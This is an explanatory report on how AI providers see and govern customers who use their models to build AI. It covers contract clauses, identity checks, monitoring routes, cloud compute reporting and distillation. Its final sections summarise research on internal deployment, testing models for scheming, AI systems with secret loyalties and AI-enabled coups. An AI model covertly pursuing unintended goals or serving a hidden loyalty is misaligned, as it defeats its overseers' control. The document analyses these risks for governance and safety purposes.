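# How AI developers can monitor and govern customers' use of AI for AI research

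## What it means to use a provider's AI to build AI

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable ones and sell access to them. Such a company is a *provider*, and any outside person or organisation that uses its model is a *customer*. Making a model is largely programming, so a model that programs well can do much of the work of making another. For example, a customer who pays for Anthropic's model Claude can have it write training code for a competing model.

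*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This includes collecting data, inventing training procedures and designing chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security, and divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems help most visibly with writing code for experiments. There is less evidence that they can monitor a large training run. In one early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts.

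*AI research automation* means using AI systems for any of this. Providers do it themselves with their own best models, often before the public can use those models. When customers do it, it raises three questions. Can a provider detect that a customer is building AI? Should it allow the work? Who gains power if it does or doesn't, and in particular, does open access let more companies build advanced AI or mostly help those already near the front?

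### What reaches the provider

Suppose an engineer's training job keeps crashing overnight. The simplest way to ask for help is through the provider's API (application programming interface), which a customer's programs use to send requests to the model. The request is a block of text containing the question, the error log, whatever code the engineer pastes in, and sometimes an attached file. A key ties it to an account. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider's software handles all of that text and can pass it through a *classifier*, a program that sorts requests into categories. Anthropic's *API and data retention* mentions a name, email address, phone number and billing data for the person behind the key.

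By default, Anthropic does not keep prompts and answers sent through its API, but it keeps those for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) and its successors, for at least 30 days because, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. AI development is also easier to recognize across many requests, since a single crash report could come from anyone training a model, but a month of them can reveal a project. OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default.

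Some business customers have an agreement for zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing once it has answered. Classifiers still check each request as it passes, so the provider mainly loses the ability to look back and connect one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to restore some of that ability. It looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would receive the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. That might be enough to notice that a customer is building something, but it would be a poor basis for judging what it is unless the customer agreed to share more.

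The engineer may instead give the problem to a coding agent, a program that lets the model work through many steps on its own. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs on the engineer's machine and, according to Anthropic's *Data policies*, sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. When the model requests a file, such as the training script, Claude Code opens it locally and puts its contents into the next prompt. When the model proposes a command, Claude Code runs it and sends back the output. Anthropic therefore receives every file the agent reads, which can be far more of a project than anyone would paste into a chat window. It does not receive files the agent doesn't open. If the agent starts a training run with a one-line command, Anthropic receives the command and any log entries the agent later reads, but the run itself happens in a data centre that Anthropic cannot observe.

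Claude Code also reports operational metrics, which contain no code or file paths and are off by default for customers who use it through a cloud company. The web version, by contrast, copies the customer's code repository onto a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and routes outgoing traffic through a proxy that logs it.

An application puts another company between the engineer and the provider. Suppose the engineer uses a programming tool that a software firm has built on OpenAI's API. The account and payment details then belong to the firm. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that such firms make their users log in, and that they attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stays the same for each user without revealing who they are. The identifier is optional. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns its customers that if they send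 no identifier, all their users appear to the provider under one identity. Anthropic lets a platform register the people it serves and the companies it resells Claude to, with details such as country and a scrambled email address. But the platform supplies these details itself, and Anthropic does not verify them, according to its *User Profiles*.

Developers see the least when the customer comes through a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells several developers' models through its Bedrock service. It copies each model into accounts run by its own staff, and it states that the developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' prompts. When Claude Fable 5 came out, customers had to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic before AWS would let them use it. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and does not pass it on. AWS's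 own staff may review the text, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS may ask customers to explain their use and may suspend those who don't reply. Anthropic's classifiers run on Bedrock and can block a request without anyone at Anthropic reading it, but Anthropic depends on AWS for the slower work of piecing a customer's project together.

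Who holds the text depends on the specific product as well as the cloud company. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic says it handles retained data the same way it does for direct customers.

Whichever of these routes the customer uses, the provider does not see how many chips the customer owns, what runs on them, or what the finished model is for. It can infer some of this from the text, and the customer can tell it more. But a customer with something to hide can withhold information or split a project across several accounts and providers.

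### Who the customers are

Providers have the most commercial reason to worry about customers that are rival frontier developers, meaning companies that train models near the limit of current capability. Developers of open-weight models are a close second. Anyone can download the parameters of these models (the numbers that training adjusts) and run them without the developer's oversight. Some of a provider's own business partners fall into these categories. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, and on December 1, 2026 it released the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

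Some firms that build AI have no ambition to build a general-purpose model. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel website and trained its search-ranking system himself. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes this as ordinary product work that start-ups increasingly do. Chip designers are also customers, and they are an awkward case because a company that makes AI processors can speed up everyone who trains large models without training one itself.

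Academics and safety researchers write training code for other reasons. A safety researcher might train a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether a test detects it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that after Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier LLM development in June 2026, critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much technical safety work, is extremely blurry if it exists at all.

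### From a search ranker to a pretraining pipeline

The tasks can be listed in order of how close they come to building a frontier model. The order is loose, since a specialist chip firm may do tasks near the bottom of the list and none near the top.

1. **Training an embedding model or a reranker.** An embedding model turns each text or picture into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find similar items by comparing lists. A reranker puts the best candidates in order. Ready built both for his website.
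2. **Fine-tuning.** The customer takes a finished model and trains it a little further on its own examples. Ready does this with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. Other companies do it with small LLMs, which they then run themselves.
3. **Making datasets, tests and reinforcement learning environments.** In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An environment is a simulated setting for such tasks, with a way of scoring the attempts.
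4. **Writing kernels.** These are the small programs that carry out the basic arithmetic on a chip. Faster kernels make the same training run cheaper.
5. **Building distributed training infrastructure.** This software splits one training run across many chips, keeps them in step and recovers when one of them fails.
6. **Designing accelerators.** These are chips made for the arithmetic that AI models need.
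7. **Building a pretraining pipeline.** Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making an LLM, in which it learns general abilities from an enormous body of text. The pipeline gathers and filters that text and feeds it through training.

Anthropic places its restrictions on Fable models towards the lower end of this list. It says they cover a narrow set of tasks, and its examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Ready objects that a few examples do not make clear what is restricted. His own reranker is very different from anything Anthropic names, so his case is weak evidence that the restrictions affect people like him. It is better evidence that any list of restricted techniques will become outdated. He points out that CLIP was a frontier research project five years ago, and he now fine-tunes it for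 a travel start-up.

A provider could instead define frontier work by scale, as training above some amount of computing power. That definition would also become outdated, though a number is easier to update than a list of techniques. But scale is a fact about the customer's computers, which the provider cannot see, and the text of a request often reveals little about it. Toner and colleagues list the typical tasks of a research engineer at a frontier company: writing code for an experiment, checking that the experiment does not crash, finding bugs, and making things run more efficiently. An engineer at a travel website does all of these too. A program that loads training data too slowly is the same problem on eight chips as on eight thousand, and the fix may be identical.

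Some requests clearly come from customers building large AI models. A company that uses AI to rank hotels, for example, has no need to recover a training run across thousands of chips. But many requests could come in the same words from either kind of customer, and only the scale and purpose of the work distinguish them.

### Copying answers and getting help

A customer can use a provider's model to build its own in two ways, which people often confuse. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a customer sends Claude 500,000 mathematics problems, saves the worked solutions and trains its own model to produce solutions like them. The customer wants the answers themselves, in large numbers. It also wants the reasoning behind them, because a model learns more from worked steps than from results alone. Anthropic accordingly lists attempts to extract a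 model's summarised thinking among the distillation attacks it blocks, and lists frontier LLM development separately.

With *research assistance*, the model does some of the work of a researcher or engineer. Toner and colleagues report that an employee at a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. A customer could ask a provider's model for the same thing. The customer's model would then learn by attempting the tasks rather than by imitating the provider's answers to them. A single suggestion about an experiment could help a developer more than thousands of copied answers, and it would take up only one line in a log.

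In practice the two overlap. Developers often have one model grade another's work or filter its training data, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". A customer who buys a million grades from a provider's model and trains on the answers that scored well is training on that model's judgements, even though it copies none of the model's text. Whether that counts as distillation depends on how the contract defines the term.

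### What open-weight models take out of a provider's hands

Everything so far assumes that the customer needs the provider. A customer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own or rented chips sends the developer no requests to log and has no account for the developer to suspend. The effect of one provider's refusal therefore depends on how much worse the best downloadable model is than the provider's own.

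*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score, and counts the days since. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind. Between releases, the lag grows by one day each day. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

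Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that public questions leak into training data or influence what developers train for. If so, the three-month estimate understates how far open models lag, and the lag may be longer for work as open-ended as AI research.

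Even on the longer estimates, a customer turned away by a provider loses only months of progress in model quality. The customer can still download a capable assistant or use another provider with looser rules. Raschka also notes that AI developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, both customers and open-weight users would be using models that trail the ones frontier developers use for their own research, and comparisons of public releases cannot measure that gap.

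## Contract terms, identity checks and access tiers up to 2025

The oldest control a provider has over customers who build AI is the contract they accept when they open an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, but they define the prohibited work differently, so one provider can allow work that another forbids.

### What the clauses forbid

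In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI forbids customers from using "Output", meaning whatever the model returns, to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. The ban therefore covers research assistance, such as copying GPT-written code into a training program, as well as distillation, in which a customer trains a model on saved answers. It applies only when the customer is developing a competing model.

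The agreement contains two exceptions. Customers may use output to develop models that mainly sort or organise data, such as classifiers and embedding models, as long as they keep those models to themselves. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 already allowed such exceptions (OpenAI, 2023). Jonathon Ready could use output to train the embedding model for his travel website under the first exception. If he sold that model to other travel firms, he would lose the exception and might be in breach, since OpenAI sells embedding models too.

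Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* go further by barring customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else do so. Anthropic lists no standing exceptions but can approve individual cases. A hospital that trains a model to read its own scans would probably not need approval, because Anthropic sells no such product.

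Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API, with no exception for classifiers. Customers also may not extract or replicate the underlying models and data, or train any model, competing or not, on the web search results that Gemini can return with its answers.

| Provider and date of terms | What the customer may not use | What it may not build | Exceptions |
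|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | The model's output | Competing AI models | In-house classifiers and embedding models; fine-tuning through OpenAI |
| Anthropic, undated (in force in November 2026) | The service | Any competing product or service, including models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google (Gemini API), March 2026 | The service | Models that compete with the service | None stated |

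Consumers face different rules. Google's general terms forbid using AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models, without mentioning competition. Taken literally, this stops a student from training a spam filter on Gemini's answers. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) contained a similarly broad ban. Google's API terms are narrower, so they allow professional developers more uses. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, without the exceptions it gives businesses. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms forbade developing competing products and gave training any AI model as an example.

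Other documents, such as acceptable use policies, can add to these clauses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers and noted that Anthropic's forbade customers to train an AI model on prompts and results. The rule applied whether or not the customer's model competed with Anthropic. It would therefore have barred the hospital from training its model on Claude's answers, which the main contract would probably have allowed.

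None of the three business contracts defines "compete". Suppose a retailer saves a year of GPT's replies to shoppers, trains a small model on them and stops paying OpenAI. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the retailer is competing, since it sells no AI but has replaced a product it used to buy. Chip designers seem to fall outside all three bans, because an accelerator is not a model and does not compete with Claude. Yet accelerator design is among the work that Anthropic restricted in June 2026. The bans depend on what the customer will end up selling, which is a poor guide to how much its work speeds up AI development.

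Large customers may also have private terms. Klyman points out that companies can negotiate more permissive contracts, and that regulators and the public may then wrongly believe that the published policy describes how people use the model. OpenAI's agreement gives a customer's order form priority over the standard text. The public clauses are therefore better evidence of small customers' terms than of large customers' terms.

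### What a provider can do about a breach

Developers can cut off a customer with little proof. Anthropic may suspend access if it "reasonably believes" that a customer is breaking the competition clause. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end any standard contract without cause by giving 30 days' notice. OpenAI may suspend a customer who violates its agreement, and can do so without warning where reasonably necessary.

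Recovering money is harder. Anthropic's contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits. A customer who spent $200,000 on Claude in that period and built a successful rival with it would owe Anthropic at most $200,000 in damages under the contract. Under OpenAI's contract, a customer who breaks the restrictions can be liable for lost profits, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply if the breach was wilful or grossly negligent. OpenAI's current business terms keep a cap based on 12 months' spending. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates those terms to January 1, 2026.

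Both companies can also seek a court order to stop the conduct. OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration but allows it to go to court over unauthorised use. Such an order is useful against a Californian start-up, but much less useful against a company that opened its accounts under false names from a country where American orders have no force.

A further weakness is that providers give up ownership of their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in the output to the customer, and Google disclaims ownership of it, so that businesses can safely use what they pay for. The providers therefore have no ownership claim over outputs that end up in somebody else's training data. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley make a broader argument in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They doubt that copyright protects model outputs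 or even model weights, which would leave little beyond contract law to support restrictions on their use.

A contract binds only the people who accepted it. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, a small chatbot, by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. But they also published the examples, so anyone could train on them without ever having had an OpenAI account.

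Alpaca is a fair example of whom the clauses deter. Its researchers had their own reputations and their university's to protect, and they followed the rule, at least for their own model. Klyman expects the same of most companies, since they are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if enforcement has gaps. Start-ups have another reason to comply, because investors and buyers will ask whether their models were built in breach of contract. The clauses are less likely to deter an anonymous group that plans to copy a model, because it has little to lose except its account.

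Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. He also warns that strict enforcement may require close monitoring of users, which threatens privacy and can increase false refusals.

Some of the contracts make monitoring easier. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. This lets Anthropic ask a suspicious customer what it is building, though the answer may be false. Google's position is less clear. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts for a limited time, only to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make legally required disclosures. The ban on competing models is in a different document, so on a literal reading, Google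 has not said that it will search those logs for customers building competing models.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Anthropic's first well-known withdrawal of access affected a customer that wasn't training a frontier model. Windsurf, a start-up, sold a coding application that ran partly on Claude. In 2025, when OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the start-up's direct access to Claude. According to *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had less than five days' notice and said it had wanted to keep paying.

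OpenAI's purchase fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July and announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. The product was much the same throughout, so access seems to have depended on who owned Windsurf. But Brookings notes that Anthropic had a second motive, because it was then building up its own coding agent, Claude Code, and selling it to the developers Windsurf was after.

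In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems is standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

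OpenAI defended benchmarking, and Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Later that month, the two companies published results from safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic objected to rival engineers using Claude to write code, so this was an early dispute over research assistance. The contract clause was enough to settle it because the customer was well known and used the service under its own name.

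Controlling access is more complicated when customers reach a model through another company's product. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose engineers had been using Claude through the coding application Cursor. In a memo that journalists obtained, an xAI co-founder told staff to expect a loss of productivity but also a push to build their own coding tools. Refusing access to a rich competitor would probably slow it down for a while and give it a reason to stop depending on the provider.

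Even then, Anthropic could not be sure it had closed every route. Brookings quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "We're not perfectly good at preventing" other companies' internal use of Claude. These cases involved open or easily traced use, so they provide very little evidence about how often providers catch customers who try to hide. To catch those customers, a provider needs the methods that companies developed against large distillation campaigns.

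### When the provider is also a competitor

Competition lawyers worry more about companies such as Cursor losing access to Claude than about OpenAI losing it. Providers used to sell mainly models, which customers used to make applications, but providers now sell applications too. Cursor had built its product largely on Claude when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held over 70% of it.

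Anthropic's clause covers any competing product, so Anthropic could decide that Cursor is in breach even if Cursor changed nothing. Software firms in law and finance have faced the same risk since Anthropic released tools for those fields in February 2026. OpenAI's and Google's clauses are narrower on paper because they cover only competing models, but they could still apply to an application firm that trains a small model of its own.

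American law probably does not forbid any of this. Brookings notes that the Supreme Court has in many cases allowed even monopolists to refuse to deal with competitors. The case usually cited is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas ended a joint ticket with its only local rival, apparently giving up profits to hurt it. A coding start-up that Anthropic dropped after supplying it for years might compare itself to that rival.

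A monopoly case against Anthropic would first require proof that it has monopoly power, and the market figures don't suggest it does. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Together the three had almost 90%, but three companies with similar clauses are not a monopoly. The law would treat an agreement among them to shut out competitors much more harshly, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

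Brookings thinks a rejected customer can usually go elsewhere, because the leading models were about equally good at coding and Chinese open-weight models offered a cheap alternative. This argument is weakened by the fact that all three American providers were moving into the same business applications, which gave each a growing reason to refuse the same customers.

Brookings favours a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, to ban unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers. Providers could still sell applications but could not deny rival applications access. Brookings doubts that Congress will pass such a law soon. Its effect would also depend on which customers count as similar. A company that wants to use Claude in a legal search tool differs from one that wants to use it to speed up a frontier training run, and a sensible regulator could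 protect the first without forcing Anthropic to supply the second. The present clause doesn't distinguish between them, which weakens any claim that it exists for safety.

### Checking who the customer is

A competition clause can only stop competitors whom the provider recognises. In 2025 providers began to ask more about who was behind an account.

Anthropic's contract has long limited customers to a list of supported regions that excludes China. A Chinese company could get around this by opening a subsidiary in a supported region such as Singapore. To prevent this, Anthropic began in September 2025 to refuse companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It argued that such companies may have to share data with their governments or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use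 its models to advance their own AI development, including through distillation. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The ownership rule is an imprecise way to govern AI research. It excludes a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore with no interest in training models, but admits an American laboratory that wants to copy Claude. Anthropic also has to find out who owns a customer, often through several layers of companies, and an owner with 49% may still control it. Ownership is still easier to check than intention, because Anthropic can confirm it in a company register if the customer has given its real name.

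In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check it calls organisation verification. Somebody at the customer's organisation submits a government-issued identity document from a supported country. OpenAI accepts each document for only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations are not eligible. Verification gives customers access to certain advanced models and features. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce misuse while keeping its best models available to others.

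Until then, customers gained standing mainly by spending money. OpenAI sorted API customers into tiers by how much they had paid and for how long, and customers in higher tiers could send more requests. A distiller with funds could climb these tiers easily. The identity check makes it harder to run hundreds of accounts, because each now needs a real person willing to show a document, and the 90-day rule prevents one person from verifying many of them.

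Summaries of a model's reasoning were among the features that required the identity check. This made sense as a defence against distillers, who want the worked steps, but the check does little to govern the use of models for AI research. OpenAI learns that a real person is responsible for the account. The identity document doesn't show who owns the organisation, what it is building or how many chips it has, so OpenAI can't use it to tell an engineer at a rival laboratory from one at a bank.

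### Structured access

Researchers proposed conditions on access to AI models well before providers imposed many. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should keep their models on their own computers and let outsiders use them under technical and administrative controls, rather than publish the models or withhold them entirely. Developers can then limit what people do with the models and make them harder to modify or reproduce.

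A customer who uses a model through an API can send it questions but cannot access its weights to remove its safeguards, as one can with an open-weight model. The developer can then give different people different levels of access. It might let the public ask questions, let a company with a signed contract fine-tune the model, and let an approved safety researcher see internal details that it shows to nobody else. It can withdraw access if something goes wrong.

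Vetted access is appealing for AI research automation because it would depend on both the customer and the project. A university could get help with a training experiment that the provider would refuse to an anonymous account. Somebody would have to make those decisions, and the provider is the natural candidate even when the applicant is its rival. By the end of 2025 the large providers had the parts of such a system, including identity checks, spending tiers and private contracts, but had not combined them into a general scheme for approving AI research. Programmes of vetted access came in 2026.

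### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies also deal with developers of large models, because they rent out the chips used for training. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check their customers as banks do. They noted that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally import the chips could therefore rent them over the internet.

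Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies gather information on customers above a threshold of computing power, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that rented chips are easier to govern than exported ones, because a cloud company can turn off a rented chip at any moment, whereas a government cannot take back an exported one. They also argued that a ban would push customers towards suppliers whom Washington cannot influence.

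To see what this would add to a model provider's own records, take the engineer whose training job keeps crashing overnight.

1. The model provider has the text: an error log, some code and a name on an account. It can tell that somebody is training a language model across many chips. It has no reliable way to tell how many, because the engineer may have removed the numbers or pasted in only part of the log.
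2. The cloud company has the bill. Suppose it shows 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. It also knows who pays, though without identity checks this may be a shell company.
3. From the bill it can estimate the size of the job. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for such work in 2024, manages around 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in a well-run training job. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the total is 21.6 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
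4. It can probably also tell training from everyday use of a finished model. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy in step for weeks, while the load from users rises and falls with the time of day.
5. If someone could match the two accounts, a request for help with a crash would become a request for help with a very large training run by a named company.

The last step matters most for a provider, and nobody had set up a way to take it. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies report to the government, not to AI developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A company's computing bill is a commercial secret, and competitors who exchange such information may break competition law, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what companies could share. Some firms already hold both kinds of record. Google and AWS both rent out chips, and Google also sells Gemini while AWS sells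 access to Claude. But a customer would have good reason to object if its cloud company used its computing records to learn about a product that competes with the cloud company's own.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much cloud companies can learn without reading customers' code or data. It concludes that billing information and basic technical measurements are probably enough to identify a frontier training run and calculate the total computing power it uses. This information does not reveal what data the customer trains on or whether it has run a particular safety test. To show these things without disclosing its secrets, a customer would need "confidential computing" services that still required development at the time.

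A computing threshold can also miss customers who use AI for AI research. Much of this research consists of small experiments, and a customer may have a model design and run thousands of them without ever starting a job large enough to report. Heim and colleagues add that customers may evade reporting by disguising their workloads or moving them to countries with weaker rules. Many of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to a company that does, so Google would have to report on itself, and Amazon on its partner Anthropic. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover such cases, so that a company could not avoid them by calling its training internal use.

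The US government began to build a system of this kind in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order told the Department of Commerce to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their chips to train very capable models. It set the initial threshold for reporting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about three times the number in the example. Heim and colleagues wanted the records to cover American customers too, and wanted cloud companies to help verify what customers said and cut off those who broke the rules.

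Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final version. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term, which stayed in place, but the duty to report AI training rested only on the revoked order. Model providers therefore spent 2025 making decisions about their customers without any public system through which they or the government could learn who was running the largest jobs.

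### Protection for researchers

The same contracts affect people who study AI systems in the public interest. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher may have to ask it to. This kind of testing, known as red teaming, can break a usage policy even if the researcher reports the result to the provider. Klyman cites work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues which found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning a promise of protection for good-faith research.

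Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Suspension is the more practical worry for most academics, because a lawsuit is unlikely but losing an account can quickly end a project. Since a malicious user could also claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Either arrangement would mean that the provider was not the only judge of research that might embarrass it.

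Providers have mostly offered narrower programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic give selected researchers credits to use their models, and both have paid outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards. These programmes support useful work, and participants know they have permission for it. But the company chooses the participants and often the questions too. Someone who wants to investigate a problem the company hasn't asked about still has to rely on its goodwill.

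A safe harbour for red teaming would also leave out much of the research at issue here, because it protects people who test a provider's model but does little for those who use it to build another. A safety researcher may want Claude's help to train a small model with a hidden flaw, or to train and publish a classifier that detects dangerous answers. OpenAI's exception for classifiers covers only those that the customer does not distribute, but academics generally want to publish theirs. Whether a published classifier breaks the contract depends on whether it competes with something OpenAI sells, and a cautious university lawyer may prefer to avoid the risk.

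## The argument of 2025 that automated AI research could concentrate power

Clauses against competing products protect a provider's business. In April 2025, two reports raised a political concern as well, arguing that a company whose AI can do AI research could pull far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing, and could become strong enough to threaten democratic government. On that view, it matters a great deal who else can use such a model and how soon.

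Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. Two days later Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Both papers discuss the risks of *internal deployment*, Stix and colleagues' term for when only the organisation that developed an AI system can use it.

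### The loop inside a developer

Suppose that in January a developer finishes training a model that can do much of an AI researcher's work. Its staff can use the model immediately. Researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable employees, so the developer has a strong reason to have many copies of the model write training code and run experiments. By summer, those experiments have produced better training methods, which make the next model stronger than it would otherwise have been. The developer then uses that model to help develop its successor. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which each new system takes over as the automated researcher.

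A rival that starts a few months behind does its research with a weaker model, so it improves more slowly and falls further back. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. They also expect it to change what companies sell. A developer that releases its best model lets competitors use it and see how good it is, so the developer may decide to release less. Some of the most capable systems might then be used only inside the company that developed them.

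In 2025 this was a forecast, but delays before release were already common. Forethought notes that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when Forethought's report was published.

The last step in the argument is that outsiders see neither the model nor the pace of research. Users, academics and competitors can all find problems in a public model, but they can't examine one that only the developer's staff can use. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries, points out that the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking the ones developers used internally.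 Governments might therefore miss a rapid improvement in, say, cyberattack abilities until it was too late to prepare.

Since April 2025, lawmakers have closed part of this gap by giving regulators more information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks. These summaries are confidential, so customers and rivals cannot see them. The state does not receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar weaknesses. In the European Union, developers must file a detailed report when they put a general-purpose model on the market, but for a purely internal model the main document is a high-level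 safety framework.

Stix and colleagues wanted developers to test internal models for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. They also proposed written rules on who may use such models, two internal oversight bodies, emergency plans made with governments, and disclosure to selected staff and government agencies. Governments could offer energy and better security in return. Under these measures, some outsiders would learn about the models without being able to use them.

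### Exclusive access and Forethought's remedies

Forethought considers how somebody could use such a lead to stage a coup. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running. Sufficiently capable AI could do that work instead. Forethought identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people with exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The third danger depends most directly on what outsiders can use. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same abilities, different groups could keep one another in check.

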